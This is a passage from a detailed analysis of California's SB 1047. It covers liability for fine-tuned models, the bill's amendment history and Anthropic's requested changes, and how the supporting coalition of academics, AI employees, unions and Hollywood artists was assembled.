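| Maximum penalty, each later violation | $45 million | None | None |

Now suppose that criminals use firm B's version to attack a power grid and do $800 million in damage. Firm B's version is a derivative of firm A's model, so the attorney general would seek to hold firm A responsible. That would require showing that firm A had broken its duties, for example by never testing what a fine-tuned copy could do, and that its model had materially enabled the attack. Firm A would then owe a penalty of up to $15 million and possibly $800 million in damages. Mowshowitz argued that a careless developer could already lose such a case under existing law, and that the bill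 mainly added the protocol as evidence and gave the attorney general clear standing to sue.

If the criminals had used firm C's version, the answer would probably be the same, but the bill's wording makes this less clear. The bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which, read literally, excludes firm C's version. This was almost certainly a drafting error. The sponsors' summary described a derivative as any copy or modified version, and Mowshowitz also assigned cheap fine-tunes to the original developer. Courts would have had to interpret the bill liberally, in line with its purposes, and firm A's original model might have materially enabled the attack in any case. Firm A's lawyers could still have relied on the literal wording. Victims could also have sued firms B and C for ordinary negligence.

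If computing prices fell by almost half before firm B began its work, its $12 million would buy 3 × 10^25 operations, and it would become the developer of a new covered model with all of firm A's duties. Mowshowitz wrote that responsibility would then pass to the fine-tuner. That is broadly right, though firm A's protocol would still have had to address the risk of someone using its model to create another covered model.

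The bill did not specify how to calculate firm B's penalty in that case. If only the cost of fine-tuning counted, the maximum would be $1.2 million for a first violation and $3.6 million for a later one. If the cost of firm A's original training also counted, the maximums would be $16.2 million and $48.6 million. The lower figures fit the text better, because the definition of a developer treated fine-tuning on this scale as the "initial training" of the new model.

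## The amendments, and what Anthropic asked for and got

The bill that reached Newsom differed greatly from the one Wiener introduced in February. He narrowed the range of companies it covered, changed its legal standard twice, and strengthened the proposed regulator before dropping it from the bill. The largest set of changes came in August, after a detailed letter from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude.

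### The version the Senate passed

In the spring, the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if the developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained at that scale. The second condition would have brought models trained with fewer operations under the law as training methods improved.

A developer could avoid most of the duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption". To claim it, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability", the bill's term for the ability to enable mass-casualty weapons and similar harms. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, such a developer only had to send the Frontier Model Division a description of how it had reached this conclusion. Developers without the exemption had to keep safeguards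 in place during training and take precautions before release.

The same post pointed out a gap that worried open-weight developers. The bill put no duties on people who fine-tuned a model, and it did not specify how much further training made a model a new one. A company that published its weights might therefore have been held responsible for a far more powerful model that someone else later built from them.

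### Changes for open-weight developers

Wiener closed this gap on 5 June, two weeks after the Senate vote. Under the new wording, anyone who fine-tuned a model using more than 25 per cent of the computing power used to train the original had made a new model and was responsible for it. For an original trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold was 2.5 × 10^25. Mowshowitz welcomed this in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* as essentially the fix he had suggested.

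MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that open-source advocates had also feared that only developers of closed models could meet the duty to shut a model down. Wiener amended the duty to exclude models that other people held under an open licence. He also limited the duty to report safety incidents to models still under the developer's control. Mowshowitz had thought the bill already meant this, but he pointed out that nobody can recall a published model in an emergency, so the exception exempted the models that were hardest to control.

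He was much unhappier about another change. To be covered, a model now had to both pass 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and the amendments removed the test of similar performance. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented older chips. If the lower figure was right, a developer could already pass the computing limit without reaching the cost limit.

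The same amendments softened the legal standard for the first time. Developers no longer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, only to give "reasonable assurance" that there was none. Under a new clause, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

Much of the pressure for these changes came from online debate. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, recorded in August, Calvin said that outsiders scrutinizing the bill in public had noticed things the drafters missed. He named Charles Foster, who commented on the bill on Twitter, and cited the test for covered models as a leading example of an amendment that followed such criticism. The narrower bill let Wiener tell startups and universities simply that they had no duties as developers unless they spent $100 million training a model.

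### Stricter rules from the Assembly privacy committee

In the next round of amendments, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, took up an objection from the California Chamber of Commerce, one of the bill's main opponents. Developers were supposed to decide before training a model whether they qualified for the limited duty exemption, but they could only find out by testing the trained model. The chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22".

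The committee's staff agreed that the exemption made no sense and removed it, though the chamber had not wanted that result. The staff reasoned that a bill based on the inherent riskiness of very large models should not fully exempt some of them. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a safety protocol and assess its model's risks.

They also closed several loopholes. The bill had counted an unmodified copy of a model as a "derivative" and exempted derivatives from most duties, so a developer could have avoided those duties by copying its model to other machines. Under another clause, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. After looking the word up in a dictionary, the staff worried that it only required developers to try, so they replaced it with a plain prohibition.

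Audits by outside firms, previously optional, became compulsory from 2028. A developer would have needed a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division before using or releasing a covered model. The Division would also have been able to revise the computing thresholds from 2027. Because the Division would now help decide whom the law covered and how strictly it applied, the staff placed it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The board had one seat each for academia, industry and the open-source community.

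Wiener got an 8–0 vote and an analysis that defended the bill at length against its critics. He also promised to keep working with the committee on enforcement, whistleblowers and the public computing cluster. But the stronger regulator made some moderate supporters uneasy. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, said the revisions at one point seemed to give the board so much power that he was inclined to withdraw his tentative support. The certificate was also close to the licensing Wiener said he had rejected, though a private auditor would have granted it. The final bill kept compulsory audits but dropped the certificate.

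### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

Anthropic (2024) sent its proposals to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee that could stop the bill. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, signed the letter, which was headed "support if amended", a formal position that promises support in exchange for named changes. Dempsey wrote that Anthropic "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". The company committed to supporting the bill if Wiener made all the changes, but said it "may or may not" support it if he made only some of them.

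Like the bill's supporters, Anthropic thought that AI systems would very likely be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent it. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that companies should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about it and have good reason to make it work.

Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement. Under the July version, the state could seek large penalties from a developer whose protocol fell short of the bill's standards, even if the developer had harmed nobody. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry with known best practices, but in AI safety those practices were still a matter of original research.

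Anthropic cited its experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety plan that was the first in the industry and less than a year old. Senior staff, including the chief executive, had worked on the policy for months but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic expected officials who had never built a frontier model to make mistakes too, and companies would then have to follow ineffective rules. It also warned that a new agency with a vague mandate might act on a political agenda and harm startups.

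Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. A company that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would not prescribe its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly make sure that companies published their protocols and told the truth about following them. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider how good the developer's protocol had been. The developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if someone else had misused the model.

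The detailed list of amendments left the state somewhat more power than this outline suggests. The state could also have acted against a company that failed to carry out its own protocol, or when there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

Anthropic compared AI with laptops to explain why a developer should answer for other people's crimes. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. But an AI developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it, and that the bill should strengthen and clarify existing liability law on this point.

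It also expected deterrence to appeal to honest sceptics. A company that considered the risks imaginary could choose not to guard against them but would bear the consequences if it was wrong.

### Why the sponsors wanted more

Calvin also liked liability, but he did not want to rely on it alone. He told 80,000 Hours that safety was a collective action problem, because each company would put profit and speed first if left to itself, even though every company might prefer a careful industry. He therefore thought the government had to require precautions before release.

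He also argued that legislators could not wait for clear evidence of danger. SB 1047 alone had taken most of a year to pass the legislature, while the computing power used for training was growing faster than exponentially. And a legislature acting after a disaster would probably write a harsher and less careful law. On The Cognitive Revolution, he compared the likely reaction to the Patriot Act, the surveillance law Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

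Deterrence has another weakness, which Anthropic did not address in its letter. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and the harm from a pandemic or a collapsed power grid could easily exceed that. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, the threat of larger ones gives it no extra reason to be careful.

Proof would also be difficult. On the same podcast, Ball asked how often investigators of a cyberattack would learn which model the attackers had used and what they had asked it. He meant this as an argument against SB 1047, whose outcome in court he found hard to predict. The objection applies even more strongly to Anthropic's proposal, which relied more on lawsuits after the event. Audits and advance duties at least create records before an attack happens.

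### The August amendments

On 15 August the appropriations committee voted 11–3 to release the bill with amendments that brought it much closer to Anthropic's position. Wiener said the amendments took the company's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

The amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division. Calvin explained that some groups had worried about excessive bureaucracy, and that the division's three most important tasks would go to the Government Operations Agency. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes at this stage were also meant to save money, because California had a very large deficit. The Board of Frontier Models stayed and grew from five members to nine.

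The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury. Developers would instead have signed an ordinary statement of compliance that created no new criminal liability. The existing law against giving false documents to a public agency would still have applied.

The third major change replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The earlier wording required a developer's protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the new wording, a court would consider how sensibly the developer had behaved rather than how confident the developer could be about the model. A company that tested thoroughly and was still surprised by its model might have failed the first standard but met the second. Calvin defended the change on these grounds, writing that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot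 foresee every harm.

Labenz saw this as a retreat from a special, higher duty to one that every company already owed. Calvin broadly agreed, but saw value in putting the duty in a statute, where executives would notice it. He also admitted on The Cognitive Revolution that it was unclear what reasonable care meant for a frontier developer, and called the vagueness "both a bug and a feature".

Other amendments made the bill stricter. Under the earlier version, developers would have sent their protocols and audit reports to the Division in confidence. Now they had to publish them with limited redactions. The state's rules for auditors became binding, and auditors could face fines for knowingly misrepresenting their findings. Compulsory audits would start in 2026, two years earlier than in the June version.

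| | Passed by the Senate, May | 5 June | 18 June | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 10^26 operations, or similar performance | 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same, with the operation count open to revision from 2027 | Same |
| When a fine-tuner becomes responsible | Not defined | Over 25% of the original computing power | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
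| Standard | Reasonably exclude the possibility of danger | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Same | Division under a five-member board | Existing agency under a nine-member board |
| Outside audits | Optional | Optional | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory from 2026 |

### What Anthropic got

The table compares the requests in Anthropic's July letter with the California Legislature's official final text.

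| Provision | Anthropic's request | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Division abolished; the agency updates thresholds, issues guidance and writes binding audit rules | Partly granted |
| Perjury | Remove | Removed | Granted |
| Pricing rules for models and cloud computing | Remove | Removed | Granted |
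| Customer checks by cloud companies | Remove | Kept | Refused |
| Whistleblower protection | Limit to direct employees, and to false statements about the protocol or failure to follow it | Also covers contractors and advisers, and dangers from any AI model | Mostly refused |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Refused |
| Fine-tuning threshold | $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Over $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Partly granted |
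| Large fines before harm | Only for having no protocol, not following it, lying about it, or an imminent catastrophic risk | Only for an imminent risk to public safety | Granted |
| Injunctions before harm | Same limits as for fines | Available for any violation | Refused |
| Protocol quality in court | A factor in judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | A factor in judging reasonable care at any time | Granted in a wider form |
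| Open-ended category of critical harm | Remove | Kept | Refused |

Wiener limited fines more than Anthropic had wanted, which weakened the part of its proposal meant to keep companies honest. Anthropic had proposed letting the state penalise a developer that published no protocol or lied about the one it had. The final text allowed a large fine only if there was actual harm or an imminent risk, and it prohibited false statements about a protocol only if they already broke another state law.

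According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, the June version allowed the attorney general to obtain an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent risk, but apparently set no such condition on the fine. The August text applied the condition to the fine and removed it from injunctions.

The change to "reasonable care" gave Anthropic only part of what it wanted. The company had asked for courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol after a catastrophe. The California Legislature made quality one of four factors in judging reasonable care, but developers would have owed that care from the start, so the state could have challenged a poor protocol before any catastrophe if it persuaded a judge.

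The final text and Anthropic's proposal both set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million for a model that cost $100 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's formula would have raised the threshold to $100 million. A company that spent $50 million fine-tuning such a model would have become its developer under the final text, if it also used enough computing operations, but not under Anthropic's proposal. The proposal would therefore have left the original developer responsible for more of the altered versions, which was a strange thing for a model developer to request. Anthropic explained that duties should fall on large companies with resources. Labenz considered even $10 million too high, because it left the makers of AI applications with too little responsibility and might be unfair to Meta.

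Several smaller requests had mixed results. Anthropic wanted courts to order companies to store a dangerous model's weights under high security rather than delete them, since deletion would destroy a very expensive asset. The final text no longer named deletion as a remedy, but it let courts grant any relief they considered appropriate. Anthropic also said that developers could not describe every test in detail before a training run lasting months. Wiener changed the bill so that developers had to record specific tests before release instead of before training, though the records still had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

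### The letter of 21 August

Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom, this time in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", which fits the table well. He wrote that the bill was substantially improved and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although the company was "not certain of this".

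The benefits Amodei listed were close to the safety core of the July letter. He said that some companies still had no safety plan, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. He thought SB 1047 would require a plan and some honesty about it, with very little downside. Because courts would take the plan into account, companies would also have a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk. Amodei thought that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, and he doubted that Congress would act in time. He also thought companies like his own could manage the cost of compliance.

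Amodei's remaining worries were mostly about how the state would use its powers. The Government Operations Agency could write binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including its vague duty of reasonable care, and this might bring back prescriptive regulation. The attorney general's power to seek injunctions was another possible "vector for overreach". He also listed the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules as unresolved. He expected all these burdens to be manageable if the executive branch showed restraint.

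The letter did not formally endorse the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* later described Anthropic as having "dithered" and then come out in support, which overstates its position. Calvin said more accurately on The Cognitive Revolution that the company had not gone all the way to supporting the bill. Still, a leading developer had told the governor that it could accept the law, which weakened the argument that compliance was impossible.

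Amodei also criticised the campaign. He warned that one of the worst outcomes for the field would be for people to associate preventing catastrophes with burdensome or illogical rules. He thought SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents "underrated this issue until very late in the process".

The pricing rules had little to do with catastrophes, and industry groups had objected to the bill in detail by April, but Wiener kept these rules and the perjury clause until August. The perjury clause continued to hurt the bill after he removed it. Calvin complained to 80,000 Hours that people who should have known better were still claiming the bill would send startup founders to prison, even though perjury requires a deliberate lie.

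Anthropic was also late, sending its letter to Wicks more than five months after Wiener introduced the bill and three weeks before the committee's decision. It may have raised the same points earlier in private, since Calvin mentioned conversations with companies in the spring that he could not discuss in detail. But until late July, no major developer had publicly given Wiener a list of changes that he could accept or refuse.

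### Did Anthropic help the bill or weaken it?

Calvin thought people had misread the July letter. He told 80,000 Hours on 19 August that "support if amended" did not mean opposition, that Anthropic had been neutral and was not lobbying against the bill, and that its detailed engagement had been helpful. He said this two days before Amodei wrote to Newsom, while the sponsors still hoped for an endorsement, so he had good reason to be generous.

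Anthropic's formal position can fairly be called "neutral", since a company can decline to support a bill without opposing it. But the word understates how much Anthropic wanted to change. The company wrote of "substantial drawbacks", asked legislators to remove the proposed regulator and most enforcement before harm occurred, and addressed all this to the person whose committee could end the bill that year. A neutral company with that much influence can get concessions that an open opponent cannot.

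Critics of the amendments could point out that the bill no longer had an office dedicated to frontier AI, and that a developer could ignore many of its duties without risking a large fine until its model had caused harm or was about to. The Los Angeles Times reported that some people believed the changes weakened the bill. Calvin himself said that when companies ask for regulation, they often mean that the state should make the rest of the industry do what they already do, and let them certify their own compliance. Anthropic's proposal partly fits this description, since the company had already published a safety plan and the state would have had no say over the contents of anyone's plan. But it differs in adding liability, which Anthropic would have faced along with its competitors.

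Anthropic was also not responsible for every August concession. Calvin attributed the removal of the pricing rules to complaints from startups and larger companies, and the fine-tuning threshold to concern for open-source developers. In June, before Anthropic wrote its letter, Wiener had promised to restructure enforcement. Anthropic's influence is clearest in the limits on fines before harm occurs and in the clause that made a protocol's quality relevant in court, because both closely follow the company's central idea.

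On balance, the critics are right that the amendments weakened enforcement, and Anthropic deserves much of the blame or credit. It is less clear that the changes made the bill as a whole worse for safety. The amended bill would have let the public read the protocols and audit reports, which developers would have shared only with the state under earlier versions. The appropriations committee might also have held the bill without some of these concessions.

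### Whom the concessions won over

It is hard to find a declared opponent of the bill who changed sides. Anthropic moved from withholding support to cautious approval, but it had never opposed the bill outright. Labenz, who had wavered in the early summer, now said he would sign it if he were governor.

Some had dismissed the earlier rounds as well. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* said the July version set the $100 million threshold "but does little else", and still objected to the criminal liability, the regulator and the effect on open models. After Wiener removed the perjury clause and the Division six weeks later, Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the August amendments were "more about optics than substance". He thought they would appease a couple of leading AI companies and do little for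 universities and open-source developers.

Meta would not discuss the amendments. A week earlier, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". On the day the committee released the amended bill, eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it. OpenAI announced its opposition the following week.

Ball gave the amendments the most credit of any opponent. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that the bill was "very much improved" and that he was now much less worried about what the regulator might do. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he accepted that a bill like it would be among the lightest ways to reduce the danger, if the danger were as foreseeable as supporters believed. Changing a deadline or a threshold could not have answered his remaining objections. He did not think the danger was that foreseeable,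 and he objected to California setting rules for the whole country and to regulating models instead of their uses.

Calvin noticed that opposition grew even as the bill became milder. He told 80,000 Hours that many opponents cared less about its details than about stopping any regulation of models before other states copied it. This is a sponsor's account of his opponents' motives, but it fits their behaviour in August better than the idea that a few more amendments would have satisfied them. It also somewhat weakens Amodei's criticism. Cutting the unnecessary burdens in March would have deprived opponents of some of their best arguments and might have kept a few moderates from joining them, but those who rejected the whole approach would have fought the bill anyway.

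The amendments won Wiener the support he needed in the legislature. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. Two weeks later, the Assembly approved it with seven votes to spare.

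## How the coalition of supporters was built

While Wiener amended the bill, the sponsors recruited supporters. In April they had a few dozen organisations, most of them small and little known outside the AI field. By the end of September they also had two Turing Award winners, several large unions, more than a hundred people from the leading AI companies and many Hollywood figures. Many of the best-known supporters joined after the legislature's last vote on 29 August, when the bill needed only Newsom's signature.

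### The professors

On 7 August, eight days before the Assembly Appropriations Committee decided whether to release the bill, four professors wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. Two were Bengio and Hinton, who came out in support that week, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). The others were Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons.

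*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Much of the professors' case was that the bill did not include measures such as licensing and strict liability. They complained that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer rules than sandwich shops or hairdressers. They also warned, as the committee was considering what to cut, that removing the bill's basic measures would be a "historic mistake".

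Some investors had dismissed the risks as science fiction. The professors replied that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This reply was weak, because the bill would have cost companies money even if the risks weren't real. Their better argument was about uncertainty. They admitted that nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or when they would appear, but they thought some catastrophes were possible within years, which left little time to prepare.

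Few legislators could judge such claims themselves. Wood and Muratsuchi admitted that they couldn't, and the letter gave members like them eminent scientists to rely on. Lessig's signature may also have reassured some people who worried about open-weight models, because he had long worked on free sharing.

Eminent scientists also opposed the bill, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun of Meta. LeCun had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) mistakenly listed LeCun among the endorsers.

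The Center for AI Safety probably helped recruit the professors. Bengio and Hinton had signed its 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the campaign published their letter on its website. In early September, a larger group of academics, again including Lessig, called the bill a "solid step forward" but acknowledged that it did not address every risk, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). On the day of the veto, the sponsors counted more than 70 academic supporters in their joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

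### People from inside the AI companies

OpenAI came out against the bill in the week after the August amendments. Two of its former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo (2024), responded within days in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*. They wrote on 23 August that they had joined the company to make its systems safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted it to do so. They said they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's opposition.

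The former OpenAI employees accused the company of making departing staff give up the right to criticise it or lose equity worth millions of dollars, of releasing GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures, and of firing a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They conceded that none of this had caused a catastrophe, but said this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. They also pointed out that their former boss, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for regulation and now opposed it.

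The two men gave legislators an example of why the whistleblower clauses might matter. OpenAI's defenders could dismiss the men as disgruntled former employees, but the statement of 9 September was harder to dismiss that way because many of its signers still worked at the companies concerned.

Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signers of a statement backing the bill, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. Axios reported about 120, and the sponsors later claimed more than 120. The signers believed that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as easier access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place. People who knew the work were thus contradicting opponents who called the bill's demands unworkable.

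The best-known signers were Hinton, who had worked at Google; Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling systems smarter than people; and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Rob Keele, the head of legal at Musk's company xAI, also signed. Saunders and Kokotajlo signed too, so the campaign's totals for different groups overlap.

Tech.co, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that 37 of the 113 signers worked for companies that opposed the bill, 19 of them at Google DeepMind. The other two thirds or so had either left such a company or worked somewhere that did not oppose the bill. The 37 signatures are the most impressive on the list because these employees publicly disagreed with their employers and had little to gain by it. But they were a tiny share of those companies' staff, and the statement is not evidence of what their colleagues thought.

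### Startups and Elon Musk

Opponents said the bill would hurt startups, so the sponsors needed startups that disagreed, and they had some from the beginning. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the 2 April hearing listed 38 supporters besides the sponsors, including the AI startups Imbue and Elicit. Many of the others were AI safety organisations, such as Redwood Research and FAR AI, or AI safety student groups at Harvard and MIT. The committee's staff described the supporters as "a host of tech companies and labor organizations", although the only union on the list was the Iron Workers.

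By 19 August, Calvin could add Notion, which makes popular software for notes and documents, to the list of supporters he gave 80,000 Hours. The sponsors' final list also included Magic.dev, a startup working on AI for programming. Most of these companies gave up little by supporting the bill, since they were unlikely to spend $100 million on training a model. But opponents were claiming to speak for companies like these, and a few such companies had now publicly disagreed with them.

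Musk had more at stake because xAI was training models large enough for the bill to cover. On 26 August, two days before the Assembly vote, he wrote on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that this endorsement excited him more than any other, because opponents had portrayed SB 1047 as an attempt by nanny-state Democrats to crush progress, and nobody could plausibly describe Musk that way. Alexander supposed that Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, deserved much of the credit.

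Musk's support probably did not impress the legislators about to vote. He had endorsed Donald Trump in July, and Democrats held large majorities in both houses. He was also suing OpenAI, so his support for a bill that OpenAI opposed could look like business rivalry. In their press release, the sponsors kept him slightly apart from the coalition. They listed the coalition first, then named him among those who had praised the bill, along with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Anthropic, whose approval was qualified.

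### Unions, women's groups and parents

The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which has nearly two million members, joined between April and June. Its California council and the Latino Community Foundation appear as new supporters in the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Neither organisation specialised in AI. Economic Security California Action, with its background in progressive campaigning, is the sponsor most likely to have recruited them. Their support let Wiener show Democratic legislators that the bill was backed by groups they already worked with and, in SEIU's case, relied on at election time.

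The June list was two names shorter than the April list. Imbue, the Iron Workers and three nonprofits no longer appeared on it. The sponsors still counted Imbue and the Iron Workers as supporters in September, so the two had probably not written to the new committee. The sponsors' final list of unions also included the United Food and Commercial Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions.

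The digital rights groups were more hesitant. In June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy both took a "support if amended" position, and the sponsors' final list included neither group.

In the second week of September, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California, sent Newsom letters that The Verge obtained. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, wrote that the dangers AI experts described "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". She told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable.

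Fund Her and ParentsTogether Action both compared AI to social media. Fund Her's president, Valerie McGinty, told The Verge that everyone had seen the harm social media did to children and how difficult that was to reverse. Ailen Arreaza, executive director of ParentsTogether Action, which claims to represent more than three million families, wrote in a letter of 17 September that parents were always playing catch-up and that Newsom now had a rare chance to get ahead of a threat (ParentsTogether Action, 2024).

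The comparison with social media was a good argument for politicians, who could remember their own slowness to regulate it and didn't need a view on bioweapons to follow the point. It was weaker as evidence about AI, because regulating one technology too late doesn't show that legislators should regulate another now. All three groups relied on the experts to argue that AI needed regulation now.

### Hollywood

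SAG-AFTRA, the screen performers' union, went on strike for 118 days in 2023, partly to stop studios from using digital copies of its members without consent. In September 2024 it wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047 and asked its 160,000 members to help.

According to The Verge, the union's letter covered the bill's rules on testing and safeguards against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or the development of bioweapons. The union wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", citing the deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses that its members had suffered. It called the bill "a measured first step" towards protecting its members and the public.

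SB 1047 did not cover deepfakes or stolen likenesses, which other bills addressed. Newsom signed two of those bills on 17 September at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles. The union announced that one required performers' informed consent for digital replicas and the other protected the voices and likenesses of dead performers. Two days later, a group of organisations asked him to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on the disclosure of AI training data. The National Association of Voice Actors published their joint letter (NAVA, 2024).

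The artists' open letter followed on 24 September, with more than 125 names. Signers included the directors J.J. Abrams and Ava DuVernay, the producer Shonda Rhimes, the songwriter Diane Warren, and the actors Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill, Pedro Pascal and Mark Ruffalo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, also signed, as did the union's chief negotiator and 12 members of its national board. By the day of the veto, the sponsors counted more than 180 artists.

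The signers thanked Newsom for the two laws on digital replicas and told him that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". They wrote that serious dangers from AI no longer belonged only to science fiction. They cited the AI employees' statement on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and said the bill would introduce the safeguards "these industry insiders are asking for". They closed by saying that they had voted for Newsom and wanted to keep believing that he stood up for everyone and "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants".

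Dean Ball credited Encode Justice with recruiting the actors, and said they included more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members. The open letter had roughly that many signers, though some were directors, producers or musicians. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* cited an anonymous person in contact with the celebrities, who said one of the signers had written the letter. Both accounts can be true, since Encode could have recruited signers for a letter that one of them wrote.

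The list was also well chosen to appeal to Newsom. Hamill, Rhimes and Abrams had supported him against the 2021 recall attempt, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. Fonda had fought oil drilling alongside him, and he had inducted DuVernay into the California Hall of Fame.

### Did the actors care about catastrophic risk?

Ball thought the alliance with actors was a mistake. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quoted, he wrote that the actors "did not know much about catastrophic risk from AI" and that some of them dismissed the possibility. He thought they disliked technology, especially AI, and would support anything that hurt it. He feared that AI safety advocates, whom he considered mostly friendly to technology, would become an ordinary anti-technology movement if they relied on such partners.

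Alexander partly agreed about the union. He wrote that SAG-AFTRA's letter made it sound willing to support almost any bill against AI, however remote from its concerns. But he thought the later open letter showed a more specific interest in existential risk, and he knew of artists whose interest went back further. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt was a long-time effective altruist and was married to a former OpenAI board member who had voted to remove Altman. Adam McKay had directed *Don't Look Up*, a film about people ignoring an approaching comet, which AI safety advocates liked as a metaphor for their own situation.

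Alexander was willing to work with people who had other motives, because he thought members of a coalition do not have to agree about everything. He disagreed with socialists on many things and did not want to become one, but he had noticed that socialist magazines covered the fight fairly. *Jacobin* summed up the fight as "capitalism versus humanity". He suspected that the left had thought AI safety advocates were stooges of the technology companies until it saw them oppose several of the largest ones.

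The wording of the letters mostly contradicts Ball. The artists wrote that they "fully believe in the dazzling potential of AI to be used for good", which people who simply dislike AI would hardly say. They named the same dangers as the bill, and they said the bill would not protect artists. The union's letter was more mixed, but Alexander was still slightly unfair, because the union discussed cyberattacks and bioweapons as well as its members' grievances.

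A letter is only limited evidence of what 125 people believe, though. Most of them did not write it, and the campaign was offering talking points and draft scripts to public figures at the time. What individuals said for themselves varied more:

- Adam Conover, a comedian, said in a video that much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", but that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks.
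- Jason Winston George, an actor on the union's board, told The Verge that he was not afraid of AI and only wanted guardrails. He compared Hinton to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb.
- Sean Astin, another board member, wrote Newsom a detailed letter of his own, arguing that no other bill regulated the very largest models and computing clusters.
- Gordon-Levitt wanted the industry to move as fast as it could "while being careful not to break anything".

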